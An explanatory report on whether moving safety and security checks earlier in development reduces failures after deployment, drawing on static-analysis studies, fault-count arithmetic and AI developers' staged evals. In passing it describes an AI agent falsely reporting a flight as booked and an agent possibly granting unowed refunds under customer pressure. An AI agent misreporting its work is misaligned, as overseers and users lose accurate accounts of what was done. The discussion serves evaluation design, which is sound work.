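# Does moving AI safety checks earlier in development reduce failures after deployment?

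## What it means to move a check earlier, and when that could reduce failures

Shift-left testing means checking a system for faults while developers are still building it, rather than when they think it is finished. The name comes from project timelines, which run from left to right, so an earlier check sits further left. Software companies have been moving security checks earlier for about two decades, and AI developers are now doing the same with safety tests of their models. Both hope to reduce deployed failures, which are faults that reach users or live systems and cause harm or could cause it. Whether earlier checks achieve this depends a good deal on what later checks would have caught anyway.

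The phrase "shift-left testing" goes back to Larry Smith, a test engineer who worked on the Tru64 UNIX operating system at Digital and Compaq. *Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers wrote code for a while, assembled it into a "base level" and passed that to a separate quality assurance (QA) department. When the security group decided to replace the login system, Smith joined the project on the first day. He wrote the test specification while colleagues were still writing the functional one, and used it to request extra log messages. Without them, a test program could confirm that a user had logged in, but not that the new code had handled the login. The messages were easy to add at that stage and would have been a nuisance to add later. He then tested each patch before it entered a base level, on lab machines that would otherwise have stood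 idle.

Smith argued mostly from cost and effort. He estimated that most base levels needed at least 75 percent less QA hardware and got about ten times as much testing. He also expected to miss fewer critical bugs. But this is one engineer's account of one project, and he didn't report how many faults customers encountered before and after the change.

### The stages of a pipeline

In its March 2026 guidelines, the US standards agency NIST (2026) describes software development in seven phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate. On a typical team, a developer writes code on her own machine and a colleague reviews the change. Each time anyone submits a change, a server combines it with everyone else's work, builds the program and runs the automatic tests. This is called continuous integration, or CI. The team later picks a version, reviews it a final time and releases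 it. Once the program is in use, the team learns about the remaining faults from its monitoring, its users or its attackers.

To build an AI model, the developer selects data and trains the model on it, adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step and saving copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The developer then trains the model further for particular skills and good conduct. Before releasing the model to the public, the company may let its own staff and systems use it, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards in a similar order: research, internal deployment, and external deployment.

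AI developers already place checks at several of these points. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, nine of the policies set out when or how often to test. Meta's includes a first round of tests on an initial checkpoint. Microsoft's includes a quick assessment during the first and largest phase of training, another after that phase and another before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making safety documentation a condition for continuing a frontier training run.

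Unlike reviewed code, which stays the same until somebody edits it, a model changes with every further round of training. A test of an early checkpoint therefore examines a different model from the one that will be released, and the result applies to the released model only to the extent that later training leaves the tested behaviour unchanged.

### Static analysis, gates, agents and evals

Static analysis examines program code for faults without running it. Suppose a developer writes a login page that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then read or change other people's records, which makes the fault a vulnerability, meaning one that an attacker can exploit. A static analysis tool searches the code for places where outside text flows into a command and prints a warning with the line number before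 anyone runs the program.

A gate is a check whose failure blocks a change, a training run or a release until someone fixes the fault or overrides the block. For example, a CI server operates a gate if it tries to log in with an empty password and rejects any change that lets the login succeed. If it only emails the test result, the test is a check but not a gate. NIST uses "control gates" more loosely, for controls that may only return feedback. The nearest equivalents in AI are the conditions under which a company promises to stop. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies and for halting deployment in nine.

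An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal, such as a customer service system that can look up an order and pay out a refund. An eval gives an AI system a task and has a program, another model or a person grade what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an eval for a refund agent dealing with a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the refund went through. A model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Checking the actual outcome matters because an agent's own report can be wrong. A flight-booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

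Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts, and so passes three in a row only about 42 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, an eval with three runs has about a 42 percent chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of four. Whether an eval finds a fault therefore depends partly on how many times it is run.

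### Cost, detection and deployed failures

People who recommend early checks tend to treat three claims as one: that the checks save money, that they find faults, and that fewer faults reach users. Any of these can be true without the others. A team that finds a bug in March instead of June may save a lot of work but still ship the same product. A scanner can report thousands of real faults that nobody repairs. A check can also keep faults from reaching users but cost more than it saves. The popular claim that a late fix costs 100 times as much as an early one concerns only money.

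Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, separates a check's direct costs, future costs and savings. The direct costs come from setting up the check, running it and removing the faults it finds. The future costs come from the faults it misses. To calculate them, Wagner multiplies the probability that the check misses a fault, the probability that the fault causes a failure in the field, and the cost of repairing it there and dealing with the consequences, then adds up the results over all faults. Wagner calculates the savings the same way, but uses the probability that the check finds the fault instead of the probability that it misses it.

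Two features of this model matter for failures after deployment. When several checks run in sequence, a later check gets credit only for faults that the earlier ones missed. Wagner also assumes that developers perfectly remove every fault they find, but concedes that this is often untrue. The assumption may do little harm when comparing techniques, which is Wagner's purpose, but it leaves out faults that reach users because developers found them and didn't fully remove them.

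### Counting what ships

A small piece of bookkeeping puts that half back. Let N be the number of faults in a system when the early check runs. The check reports some share of them, which is its recall. Developers repair some share of the reported faults, which is the fix rate. The share of faults that the early check actually removes is

e = recall × fix rate

A tool that reports 62.5 percent of the faults, to developers who repair 80 percent of what it reports, removes half of them. A tool that reports every fault to developers who repair every second one does no better. The release check then catches a share l of whatever remains, and the team repairs those faults before shipping. The number that ships is

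N × (1 − e) × (1 − l)

Precision, the share of a check's reports that are real faults, is not in the formula, but it can affect the fix rate because people who receive many false alarms may stop acting on the real ones. Evals also produce false alarms. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

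Suppose there are 100 faults and a release check that catches 60 of them on its own. The table shows the results of adding an early check that removes 50 faults, and of replacing the release check with the early one.

| Arrangement | Faults left after the early check | Caught at release | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release check only | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both checks, catching faults independently | 50 | 30 | 20 |
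| Both checks, where the early one removes only faults that the release check would have caught | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Early check only | 50 | none | 50 |

The early check has the same recall and fix rate in the two middle rows, but deployed failures fall by half in one and do not fall at all in the other. With full overlap, the early check removes 50 of the 60 faults that the release check would have caught, leaving 10 that it can catch and 40 that it cannot. The release check's share l drops from 60 percent to 20 percent, although the check itself has not changed. So l depends on both the release check and the faults that reach it. An evaluator who measured only the early check would report 50 faults removed in both cases.

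Fewer faults could ship than if the checks were independent. If the early check removed all 40 of the faults that the release check misses, plus 10 others, none would ship. With the same two success rates, anywhere from 0 to 40 faults could ship, and narrowing that range requires knowing which faults each check misses.

### How much two checks overlap

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when independence is a fair assumption. They give every possible fault a difficulty for each check, namely the probability that the check misses it. Suppose that for any single fault the two checks succeed or fail independently. It is tempting to conclude that they are independent overall, and in general they are not. If the first check has missed a fault, the fault is probably a hard one, and the second check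 is then more likely to miss it too. Averaged over all faults,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(A, B)

where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive when the same faults are hard for both checks and negative when faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the table above it is 0 in the independent case and 0.2 in the case of full overlap.

When the same kind of check is used twice, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. The second check therefore finds fewer faults than it would if the two were independent, unless all faults are equally hard to find. Static analysis is an extreme example. Wagner notes that if a tool has no pattern for a fault, more effort with that tool won't find it, so a second scan of unchanged code will miss whatever the first missed.

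Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test the running program, and planted eight faults in each of two programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Some faults were much easier for one group to find than for the other. Fifteen percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers missed another. The figures below pool both programs and assume that every missed fault ships.

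| Checks applied | Faults missed, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Testing once | 48.3 |
| Code checking once | 42.6 |
| Testing twice, by different people | 30.6 |
| Code checking twice, by different people | 24.4 |
| One of each | 18.9 |

If the two methods were independent, the expected figure for one of each would be 20.6, and the mixture did slightly better. In one of the two programs, it did slightly worse than expected, 19.9 against 19.4. The participants were students, and there were only sixteen planted faults, each findable by either method, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide to how a modern scanner would perform. The results do show that two quite different methods can come close to independence, and that the gain from a second check depends heavily on using a different method.

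There is reason to expect failures to overlap more in AI safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety measures that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together, in which case nine of the ten add nothing. They also examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evals, so it supports the worry about two successive evals only by analogy.

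*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a more direct argument about software that one AI model writes, another defends and a third tests. If the three were trained similarly, the second may overlook the flaws that the first tends to introduce, and the third may not test for them. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. If a company has one model grade its early evals and a closely related model grade its release evals, its results may be closer to the row of the first table where 40 faults ship than to the row where 20 do.

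### Adding a check and moving one

"Shifting left" can mean adding an early check while keeping the release check, or replacing the release check with the early one. In the first example, adding the early check lowers the number of shipped faults to between 0 and 40, while replacing the release check raises it to 50. Replacement helps only if e is larger than the share of faults that the release check caught. In the railway data, replacing testing with code checking would have reduced missed faults from 48 to 43 per 100, because the checkers were somewhat better at finding faults. Using both would have reduced them to 19, at roughly double the effort.

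If a company runs the same check sooner, the check's recall is at best unchanged. Fewer faults can ship only if developers repair more of what the check reports, or if the company spends what it has saved on further testing. An early check also cannot catch faults that do not yet exist when it runs. Suppose 20 more faults enter the system afterwards, through later edits, later training or a new tool for an agent. Then 28 faults ship if the company runs both the early and late checks and they are independent, compared with 70 if it runs only the early check.

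In Wagner's model, faults propagate, which favours early checks. One mistake in the requirements can produce several in the design, the code and even the test specifications. Removing the original mistake in time prevents all the later ones, but a count that starts with a fixed N leaves out this benefit.

Some faults, though, are found only late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evals had not captured, so running those evals earlier would not have helped. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new evals, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

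Once a patch had passed his early tests, Smith skipped most of the later ones on ordinary base levels and confirmed only that the right patch was present. He acknowledged that another group's patch might break a hardware configuration he had skipped, so he still ran the complete tests on critical base levels, such as those before the beta release and the first shipment to customers. He reports that no such bug ever turned up.

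Current guidance in both fields also favours adding early checks while keeping later ones. NIST advises developers to run analysers before they submit code, but it also includes final security checks at release and advises that automated controls should support manual authorisation of a release, not replace it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

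Even if the release check formally stays in place, it may become less thorough. Reviewers who know that a system has passed an early check may look less carefully, or their managers may give them less time. In the example with 100 faults and independent checks, the whole benefit of the early check disappears if the release check drops from catching 60 percent of the faults that reach it to catching 20 percent.

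## What static analysis finds and what it misses

An early check can help remove only the faults it reports, so its recall (the share of real faults it reports) limits how much it can help users. Researchers have measured the recall of static analysis tools by running them on real programs with known vulnerabilities. In the three main studies, the best single tool gave a warning of any type near at most about half of the faults, and it named the right type of fault much less often.

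### How an analyser follows untrusted input

Suppose a website lets customers download monthly reports. The Python code might look like this:

```
1  name = request.args["file"]
2  path = "/srv/reports/" + name
3  return open(path).read()
```

The developer expects customers to ask for a file such as `march.pdf`. But `../` in a file path means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` gets a system file that lists the server's user accounts. This vulnerability is called path traversal.

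Syntactic analysers, the simplest kind, search a program's text for risky patterns, such as any call to `open`. A semantic analyser also works out the order in which lines can run and where each value can travel. It has a list of sources, where outside data enters a program, and a list of sinks, operations that become dangerous when an outsider controls their input. Line 1 contains a source, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted. Line 2 builds `path` from `name`, so `path` is tainted too. On line 3 the tainted value reaches `open`, a sink, and the analyser prints a warning that shows the route from line 1 to line 3.

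Now suppose the developer tries to fix the fault by adding a line after line 1:

```
name = name.replace("../", "")
```

A program that deletes every `../` from a request can still leave one behind. If a visitor sends `..././`, deleting the `../` inside it joins the remaining characters into another `../`. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a default rule in CodeQL, a widely used analyser, that misses faults like this one. The rule treats a value as safe once the program has checked or cleaned it in any way, even if inadequately.

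A stricter rule could ignore all such checks, but then it would complain about safe code. Suppose the developer removes the bad fix and writes this instead:

```
if name not in ["march.pdf", "april.pdf"]:
    return "No such report"
```

With the new check, nobody can reach any other file. But outside data still travels from line 1 to `open`, so an analyser that doesn't account for the check raises a false alarm. To be right in both cases, the analyser would have to work out what each check does, and no analyser can do that for every program. People who write rules therefore have to choose between more false alarms and more missed flaws.

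### Tests on known vulnerabilities

Most tests of static analysis tools use the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in released software. Researchers collect vulnerable versions of programs, run the tools and check whether a warning appears in the right place. The results depend heavily on what they count as the right place.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six tools on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities and 1.15 million lines of code, nearly all of it in C. Under the most lenient rule, a tool was counted as finding a vulnerability if it gave any warning in at least one of the affected functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The best tool, an unnamed commercial product, found 53 percent. The figure fell to 30 percent when the warning also had to name the right broad class of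 fault, and to 20 percent when the tool had to do this in every affected function.

Li and colleagues tested seven free tools on 165 vulnerabilities in Java programs. The best one, Horusec, found 12.7 percent, and all seven together found 29.1 percent. The tools found none of the 38 vulnerabilities in a widely used library called jackson-databind, which were all of the same type. Without that library, the seven tools together would have found about 38 percent.

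*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) came closer than either study above to showing what a tool would have reported while developers were still writing the code. It tested five free tools on the code as it stood at each of 815 changes that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. The best tool, Flawfinder, warned about at least one vulnerable function in 52 percent of the changes.

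The table compares the best single tool in each study. In both columns, a warning in one affected function is enough.

| Known cases | Any warning | Warning of the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 192 vulnerabilities, mostly in C | 53% | 30% |
| 165 vulnerabilities in Java | 28% | 13% |
| 815 changes in C and C++ | 52% | 38% |

Running several tools helps because they have different rules. On the lenient measure, the best combination of tools in the study by Lipp and colleagues found 70 percent of the vulnerabilities, and the five tools that Charoenwet and colleagues used flagged 78 percent of the changes. More elaborate analysis was not reliably better. Horusec and Flawfinder, which match patterns in the text, outperformed tools that trace data through the program. The comparison in the C study was a little unfair to CodeQL. It had produced no results for one group of programs after running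 for more than two weeks, so it scored zero on 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities.

Checking each change as it arrives can miss vulnerabilities because developers often introduce them over several changes. In Charoenwet and colleagues' data, an average of 2.5 changes contributed to each vulnerability. They cite earlier work in which the average was 18 for SQL injection, the type of fault in the login page described earlier. An analyser that runs after the first few changes may have nothing to report because the fault is not yet complete. It can still detect the fault at a later change if it checks the surrounding code as well as the new lines.

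### How many warnings are real

The lenient column in the table overstates the tools' performance because it counts any warning in a vulnerable function as a success, even if the warning is about something else. To check how often this happens, Charoenwet and colleagues read a sample of 400 warnings from vulnerable functions. Only 7 percent concerned the vulnerability. Another 17 percent had either the right line or the right problem but not both, and 76 percent were unrelated to it.

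Such warnings might still be useful if they make a reviewer look at the right function. The same researchers calculated what would happen if reviewers had time for only a quarter of the changed lines and read the functions with warnings first. In relative terms, the most helpful tool for each measure raised recall by 5.6 percent and precision by 12 percent, so a recall of 50 percent would become about 53 percent. The calculation assumes that reviewers start with the functions that have warnings, which real reviewers may not do.

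Precision is harder to measure than recall, because a warning that matches no known vulnerability may be a false alarm or a fault nobody has discovered yet. Lipp and colleagues so counted how many functions each tool flagged. Adding four more tools to the best one found 34 more vulnerabilities but raised the share of flagged functions by 15 percentage points. With about 55,000 functions in the test programs, that comes to roughly 240 extra functions to inspect for each extra vulnerability.

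Li and colleagues ran each tool again on the repaired version of the program, where a tool that had recognised the fault should stop reporting it. Of the 17 vulnerabilities that SpotBugs had found with a security plug-in, only 1 was no longer reported after the repair, compared with 15 of Horusec's 21. So SpotBugs had mostly reacted to code that looked suspicious both before and after the repair.

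Precision was lowest for JavaScript. *Study of JavaScript Static Analysis Tools for Vulnerability Detection in Node.js Packages* (2023) tested nine tools on 957 vulnerabilities. The three best tools together detected 57.6 percent, a high rate for this kind of research, but their precision was 0.11 percent. At that precision, a developer would have to read about 900 reports to find one real vulnerability.

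Warnings are also spread very unevenly across packages. Ruohonen, Saddiqa and Sierszecki (2024), in *A Static Analysis of Popular C Packages in Linux*, ran the analyser built into a standard C compiler on 3,538 software packages and got 33,817 security-related warnings. One package, a set of chat services, produced 40 percent of them, while 89 percent of the packages produced none. The researchers did not check which warnings were real. A package without warnings may be well written, or it may contain only faults that the analyser cannot detect.

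Recall over all the faults that developers write could be a good deal higher than the table suggests. Every vulnerability in these three studies had survived in released software before it was found and catalogued. Lipp and colleagues cite a study in which most open-source projects already used some static analyser. If those tools caught the easy faults while developers were writing the code, only the difficult ones reached the catalogue and the tests. A team that has no scanner yet should therefore expect higher recall than the table shows, while the table is a closer guide for a team that already scans its code and is considering another tool.

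### Why artificial tests give higher scores

Many older evaluations used programs with deliberately planted faults. According to Lipp and colleagues, detection rates in these evaluations were often around 80 percent, and 100 percent for certain types of vulnerability.

Li and colleagues ran their seven tools on the 165 real vulnerabilities and on the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial set of 2,740 small cases, about half of which contain a fault. Contrast came first on the benchmark, scoring 84 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it came last on the real vulnerabilities, finding 1 of the 165.

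In a typical artificial case, much like the report example above, the program reads a value from the visitor's browser, adds it to a file name and opens the file, all within a few lines. Li and colleagues contrast this with CVE-2018-9159, a real path traversal vulnerability. There, one part of the program receives the path, cleans it inadequately and stores it in an object, and another part later retrieves and uses it. Unlike in the artificial case, an analyser has to connect the two parts through the stored value and detect that the cleaning was inadequate.

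The complexity of the code seems to affect how well static analysis works more than whether the code is real or was written as a test. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) supports this, because the tools in it did about equally well on artificial and real vulnerabilities. Both sets consisted mainly of faults that a tool can recognise from the way an app uses certain sensitive functions, and these patterns look much the same in a real app as in a test case. NIST (2023), in a five-year comparison of tools, likewise found that effectiveness varied a lot with the type and complexity of the bug. For the same reason, an eval made of short, tidy tasks may overstate how well an AI agent will do on long, messy ones.

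Researchers disagree somewhat about why tools miss faults. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) summarizes earlier work as showing that most missed faults either had no rule or were specific to one field of application. Li and colleagues examined the 117 vulnerabilities that all seven tools missed and found that only 3 had no rule in any tool. For about 90, at least one tool had a relevant rule, but it was too crude to work. The other 24 were hard for any static tool to find, such as faults that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory or computing time. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as having a rule. A tool may have a general rule for path traversal but none for the particular way a program builds its file paths. In an example from Charoenwet and colleagues, CodeQL had rules for insecure connections, but some of them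 covered only functions from one popular encryption library, and the vulnerable program used functions supplied by Windows.

### Tools as supplied and tools with added rules

A team can reduce such misses by switching on more rules or writing its own. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, asked developers whether they do this. They recruited nearly all participants through a paid survey service and included invented tools in the screening questions to exclude people who were bluffing. This removed 260 of 1,263 respondents, and only 204 of the remaining 1,003 used static security tools.

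Among the 164 users who answered the questions about settings, 54 percent had not configured their tools, 59 percent used only one tool, and 40 percent used a single tool with its default settings. Less experienced users were less likely to have changed any rules, and only 6 of the 32 with less than a year's practice had done so. Users who changed rules mostly wanted to find more vulnerabilities, and relatively few prioritized reducing the number of warnings. The 62 percent of users who ran a tool automatically in their build and release pipeline were no more likely than the others to have configured their tools. These percentages come from a small, self-selected group, but they suggest that results for tools with default settings are relevant to many teams.

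In *Semgrep* (2024), four of the same researchers measured how much configuration improves detection. Four tools each found between 11.2 and 26.5 percent of the known vulnerabilities in a collection of production code. Together they found 38.8 percent. The researchers then studied what the tools had missed and wrote new rules for one, also called Semgrep. Its detection rate rose from about 16 percent to 44.7 percent, higher than the four tools' original combined rate.

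That result probably overstates what a team would gain on its own code. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing which vulnerabilities the tools had missed. A team cannot do that for vulnerabilities it has not yet discovered, though it can write a rule after each one that gets through to catch the next of the same kind. New rules may also produce more false alarms, which a detection rate does not count.

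### What testers find that scanners don't

The previous section showed that a second check is most useful when it finds different faults from the first. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* (Elder and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a large open-source medical records system by comparing static analysis with three ways of attacking the system while it runs. In systematic manual testing, people follow a plan they wrote in advance. In exploratory manual testing, they use their experience to decide what to try as they go. In dynamic testing, a tool sends the attacks automatically.

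Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but the exploratory testers found more severe ones. Each of the four methods found vulnerabilities that the other three missed. Replacing the manual testers with an early scan would therefore leave some vulnerabilities undetected, possibly including severe ones.

In *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, a master's thesis by one of the later study's co-authors, Metro (2020) had already found that the methods tend to discover different types of vulnerability. Metro recommended static analysis for mistakes in the code and systematic manual testing for flaws in the design. In the thesis, automated attacks found the most real vulnerabilities per hour, but in the later study manual testing was at least as fast as the automated methods. The two works tested too few systems to justify choosing a method for its speed.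 The finding that the methods complement each other is better supported, since it appears in both works and agrees with the railway experiment described earlier.

### Language models as code scanners

A language model can look for vulnerabilities without anyone first listing the sources and sinks. In principle, it can work out that deleting `../` once is not enough, or that a path stored in one part of the program is retrieved in another. The older tools lacked these kinds of reasoning in most of the cases Li and colleagues examined. But a model can also describe a fault that isn't there, and its answer may change between runs.

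Reviews of earlier research give reason for caution about test scores. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a review of 98 studies of AI-based detection from 2018 to 2023, which reported poor datasets and weak generalisation to real-world settings. A second review, of 58 studies up to 2024 that used language models to find and repair vulnerabilities, noted a shortage of good datasets and realistic evaluation. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) cites four more studies in which detectors trained on examples did worse on data that was more realistic or differed from their training data. The older tools show much the same gap between artificial and real tests.

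Models have improved greatly since most of that work, so their old scores are out of date. So are the results for the conventional tools, whose tested versions date from 2018 to 2023. The measurement problems remain. A model's training data may include descriptions of a well-known vulnerability and even the repaired code. Finding that vulnerability again would prove little, so a fair test needs faults that became public after the training data ends. Recall also means little without a count of false alarms, because a scanner that flags every function as vulnerable would have perfect recall. Li and colleagues ran the scanner again on the repaired program, a method that would work just as well for a language model.

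Unlike a conventional static analyser, a model acting as an agent can run the program and try out the attack it has described. Lipp and colleagues point out that tests on a running program don't produce false alarms, since every failure they trigger shows an actual weakness. A scanner that reports only attacks it has carried out successfully should therefore have far better precision. However, it needs a working copy of the program, which may not exist when a developer submits a half-finished change, and it doesn't report real faults that it failed to exploit.

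Less is known about how well these tools work inside companies. Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed 57 studies that gathered evidence directly from practitioners. Most of the studies offered guidelines or lessons learned, and fewer evaluated a particular tool or technique in use. The practitioners complained of tools that were hard to understand, configure or fit into their routine. A model that explains its findings in plain language might be easier to understand, but someone still has to decide who deals with those findings.

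### Faults that are not in the code

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found that they mostly look for low-level coding mistakes. Only 11.8 percent of the analysers came with a claim to have found an exploitable vulnerability. The survey lists insecure design, wrong configuration, weak logging and risks from outside suppliers among the areas needing more attention.

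Better rules will help with some of these, but a design error can leave nothing in the code for a rule to match. Suppose a hospital decides that every doctor may open every patient's record, and the developers build exactly that. Each database command is safe and each login check works. An analyser that reads only the code can't detect that the decision was wrong, because nothing in the code shows that a doctor should see only some patients' records. A person or a language model could find the problem by comparing the program with the hospital's written policy on who may see what, if one exists.

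Configuration faults can appear after the last scan. An administrator might leave the factory password on a live server, or open a private database to the internet during an emergency and forget to close it. Some analysers read configuration files stored with the code, but finding a setting that someone changed by hand on the server requires a check of the live system.

Static analysis is also harder to apply to an AI agent, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from the trained model and not from code. For the refund agent described earlier, static analysis can show that the model's output reaches the payment function and that the program refuses any refund above 100. It cannot show whether the model will approve a refund of 90 that the company doesn't owe if a customer keeps asking.

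## How the timing of a finding affects the cost and likelihood of a fix

A fault that a check reports still ships if nobody repairs it. People who favour early checks expect repairs to cost less soon after the mistake, and developers to be more willing to make them. The claim about cost is far better known, usually as the statement that a fault costs 100 times as much to fix after release. But the evidence about willingness is better, and willingness more directly affects which faults reach users.

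### Where the figure of 100 came from

The software engineer Barry Boehm wrote about rising repair costs in 1976 and plotted them in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, using data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His curve showed that a mistake in the requirements (the description of what a program should do) became about 100 times more expensive to fix over the course of a large project. A second curve, for small projects, rose less steeply.

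Boehm revised the ratio several times. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a 1988 paper in which Boehm and Philip Papaccio put it at 50 to 200 for requirements faults that reached the field. Boehm and Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" partly because the ratio was closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. Good design could also lower the ratio for large critical systems by confining most repairs to small, self-contained parts of the program.

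Many articles credit a similar figure to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported beliefs in software engineering, traces the figure in his online notes, *Rubric*, to a textbook by Roger Pressman. The textbook gives relative costs of 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites course notes from 1981. The institute was essentially a training programme for IBM employees, not a research body, so the numbers probably came from somewhere else. Any project data behind them date from 1981 at the latest.

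A companion note in *Rubric* traces the reference through later works. A 2003 article called the course notes a "monograph", and a 2006 web article said that the institute "has reported" the costs. The web article's main sentence is garbled and doesn't match the chart beside it. Bossavit nevertheless found a phrase from it on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly articles.

He also criticizes Boehm's curve. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes him as saying the evidence "just isn't up to any reasonable standard of 'research'".

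*Secure By Design* (2024), from the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, raises similar doubts about the savings from early fixes. The committee found no evidence that the IBM institute was an official research body, and it could not tell which costs Boehm's figure included. It reported general agreement that finding vulnerabilities early saves money, but it found no hard numbers and asked for new studies. If those studies found no measurable financial effect, the committee said, it might make sense to stop using economic arguments to promote secure development.

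### Fix times in 171 projects

The claim that faults take longer to resolve when they are found later has poor sources, but it may still be true. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work and log each fault, including the stages at which it was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test session by the number of faults it turned up. The resulting time per fault covers finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. If anything, this method overstates the time late fixes take, because a long test session may turn up only one or two faults.

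The table shows the median minutes per fault. The first column of times is for a developer's review of her own work at the stage where the fault arose. Unit tests check small parts of a program separately, integration tests check the parts together, and system tests check the whole.

| Fault arose in | Own review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
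| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

If Boehm's curve held here, the numbers in the top row would climb steeply from left to right. The largest rise in the table, from 13 minutes to 33, was not statistically significant. The only significant comparison in the study was for faults from project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix during requirements review and 24 during unit testing. At the 90th percentile, a requirements fault took 42 minutes to fix in review and 126 in system testing, which is also a less steep rise than Boehm's curve predicts.

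Menzies and colleagues concluded only that the effect doesn't always hold. Their data stop at delivery, so they cannot directly test a claim about repairs after release. The researchers reply that earlier studies found steep increases even before delivery, so similar increases should have appeared in their data too. That is a fair argument against Boehm's curve, but costs could still jump at release, when a company has to get the repair to its customers.

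The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. They all used a method that the employer of two of the researchers had developed to reduce risk early. About a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation, and the analysis did not account for severity.

Medians can also obscure a few very long repairs. If 95 faults take ten minutes each to fix and five take forty hours each, the median and the 90th percentile are both ten minutes, but the average is more than two hours. A manager who pays for all the repairs needs the average, because it reflects the total time spent.

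### Modelling projects without static analysis

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports such averages for 35 projects in three organisations that used static analysis and kept the same kind of detailed logs. Nichols also worked on the previous study. Organisation A worked on avionics, B on business intelligence and C on design automation. The table shows the average times to fix a fault, converted to minutes.

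| Stage at which the team fixed the fault | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own code review | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Inspection by colleagues | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Unit test | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| Integration test | 31 | 8 | 26 |
| System test | 236 | 9 | 13 |
| After release | – | 261 | 33 |

The dash marks a stage at which A removed almost no faults. The pattern depends a lot on the organisation. At A, whose teams had 30 to 48 people, a fix in system testing took over 40 times as long as one in code review. This fits Boehm's view that costs rise faster on large projects. At B, fixes took under 20 minutes until release and more than four hours afterwards, a jump that the study of 171 projects could not have detected. At C, a fix after release took only about four times as long as one in code review. A few very hard cases could have produced the big jump at either A or B.

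Neither study shows what would have happened if a team had found the same fault sooner. A fault first found in system testing has already gone undetected through several reviews and tests, so it may be unusually obscure and might take hours to fix at any stage. Some of the difference in cost between early and late fixes may therefore come from the faults themselves rather than the delay. Boehm's comparison has the same weakness.

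Nichols also estimated that static analysis reduced both the faults left in the finished products and the total effort. At C, the density of faults after testing fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines of code. At B, 11 percent fewer faults escaped, and the total effort barely changed. These figures come from a planning model, not from observing any of the teams working without the tools.

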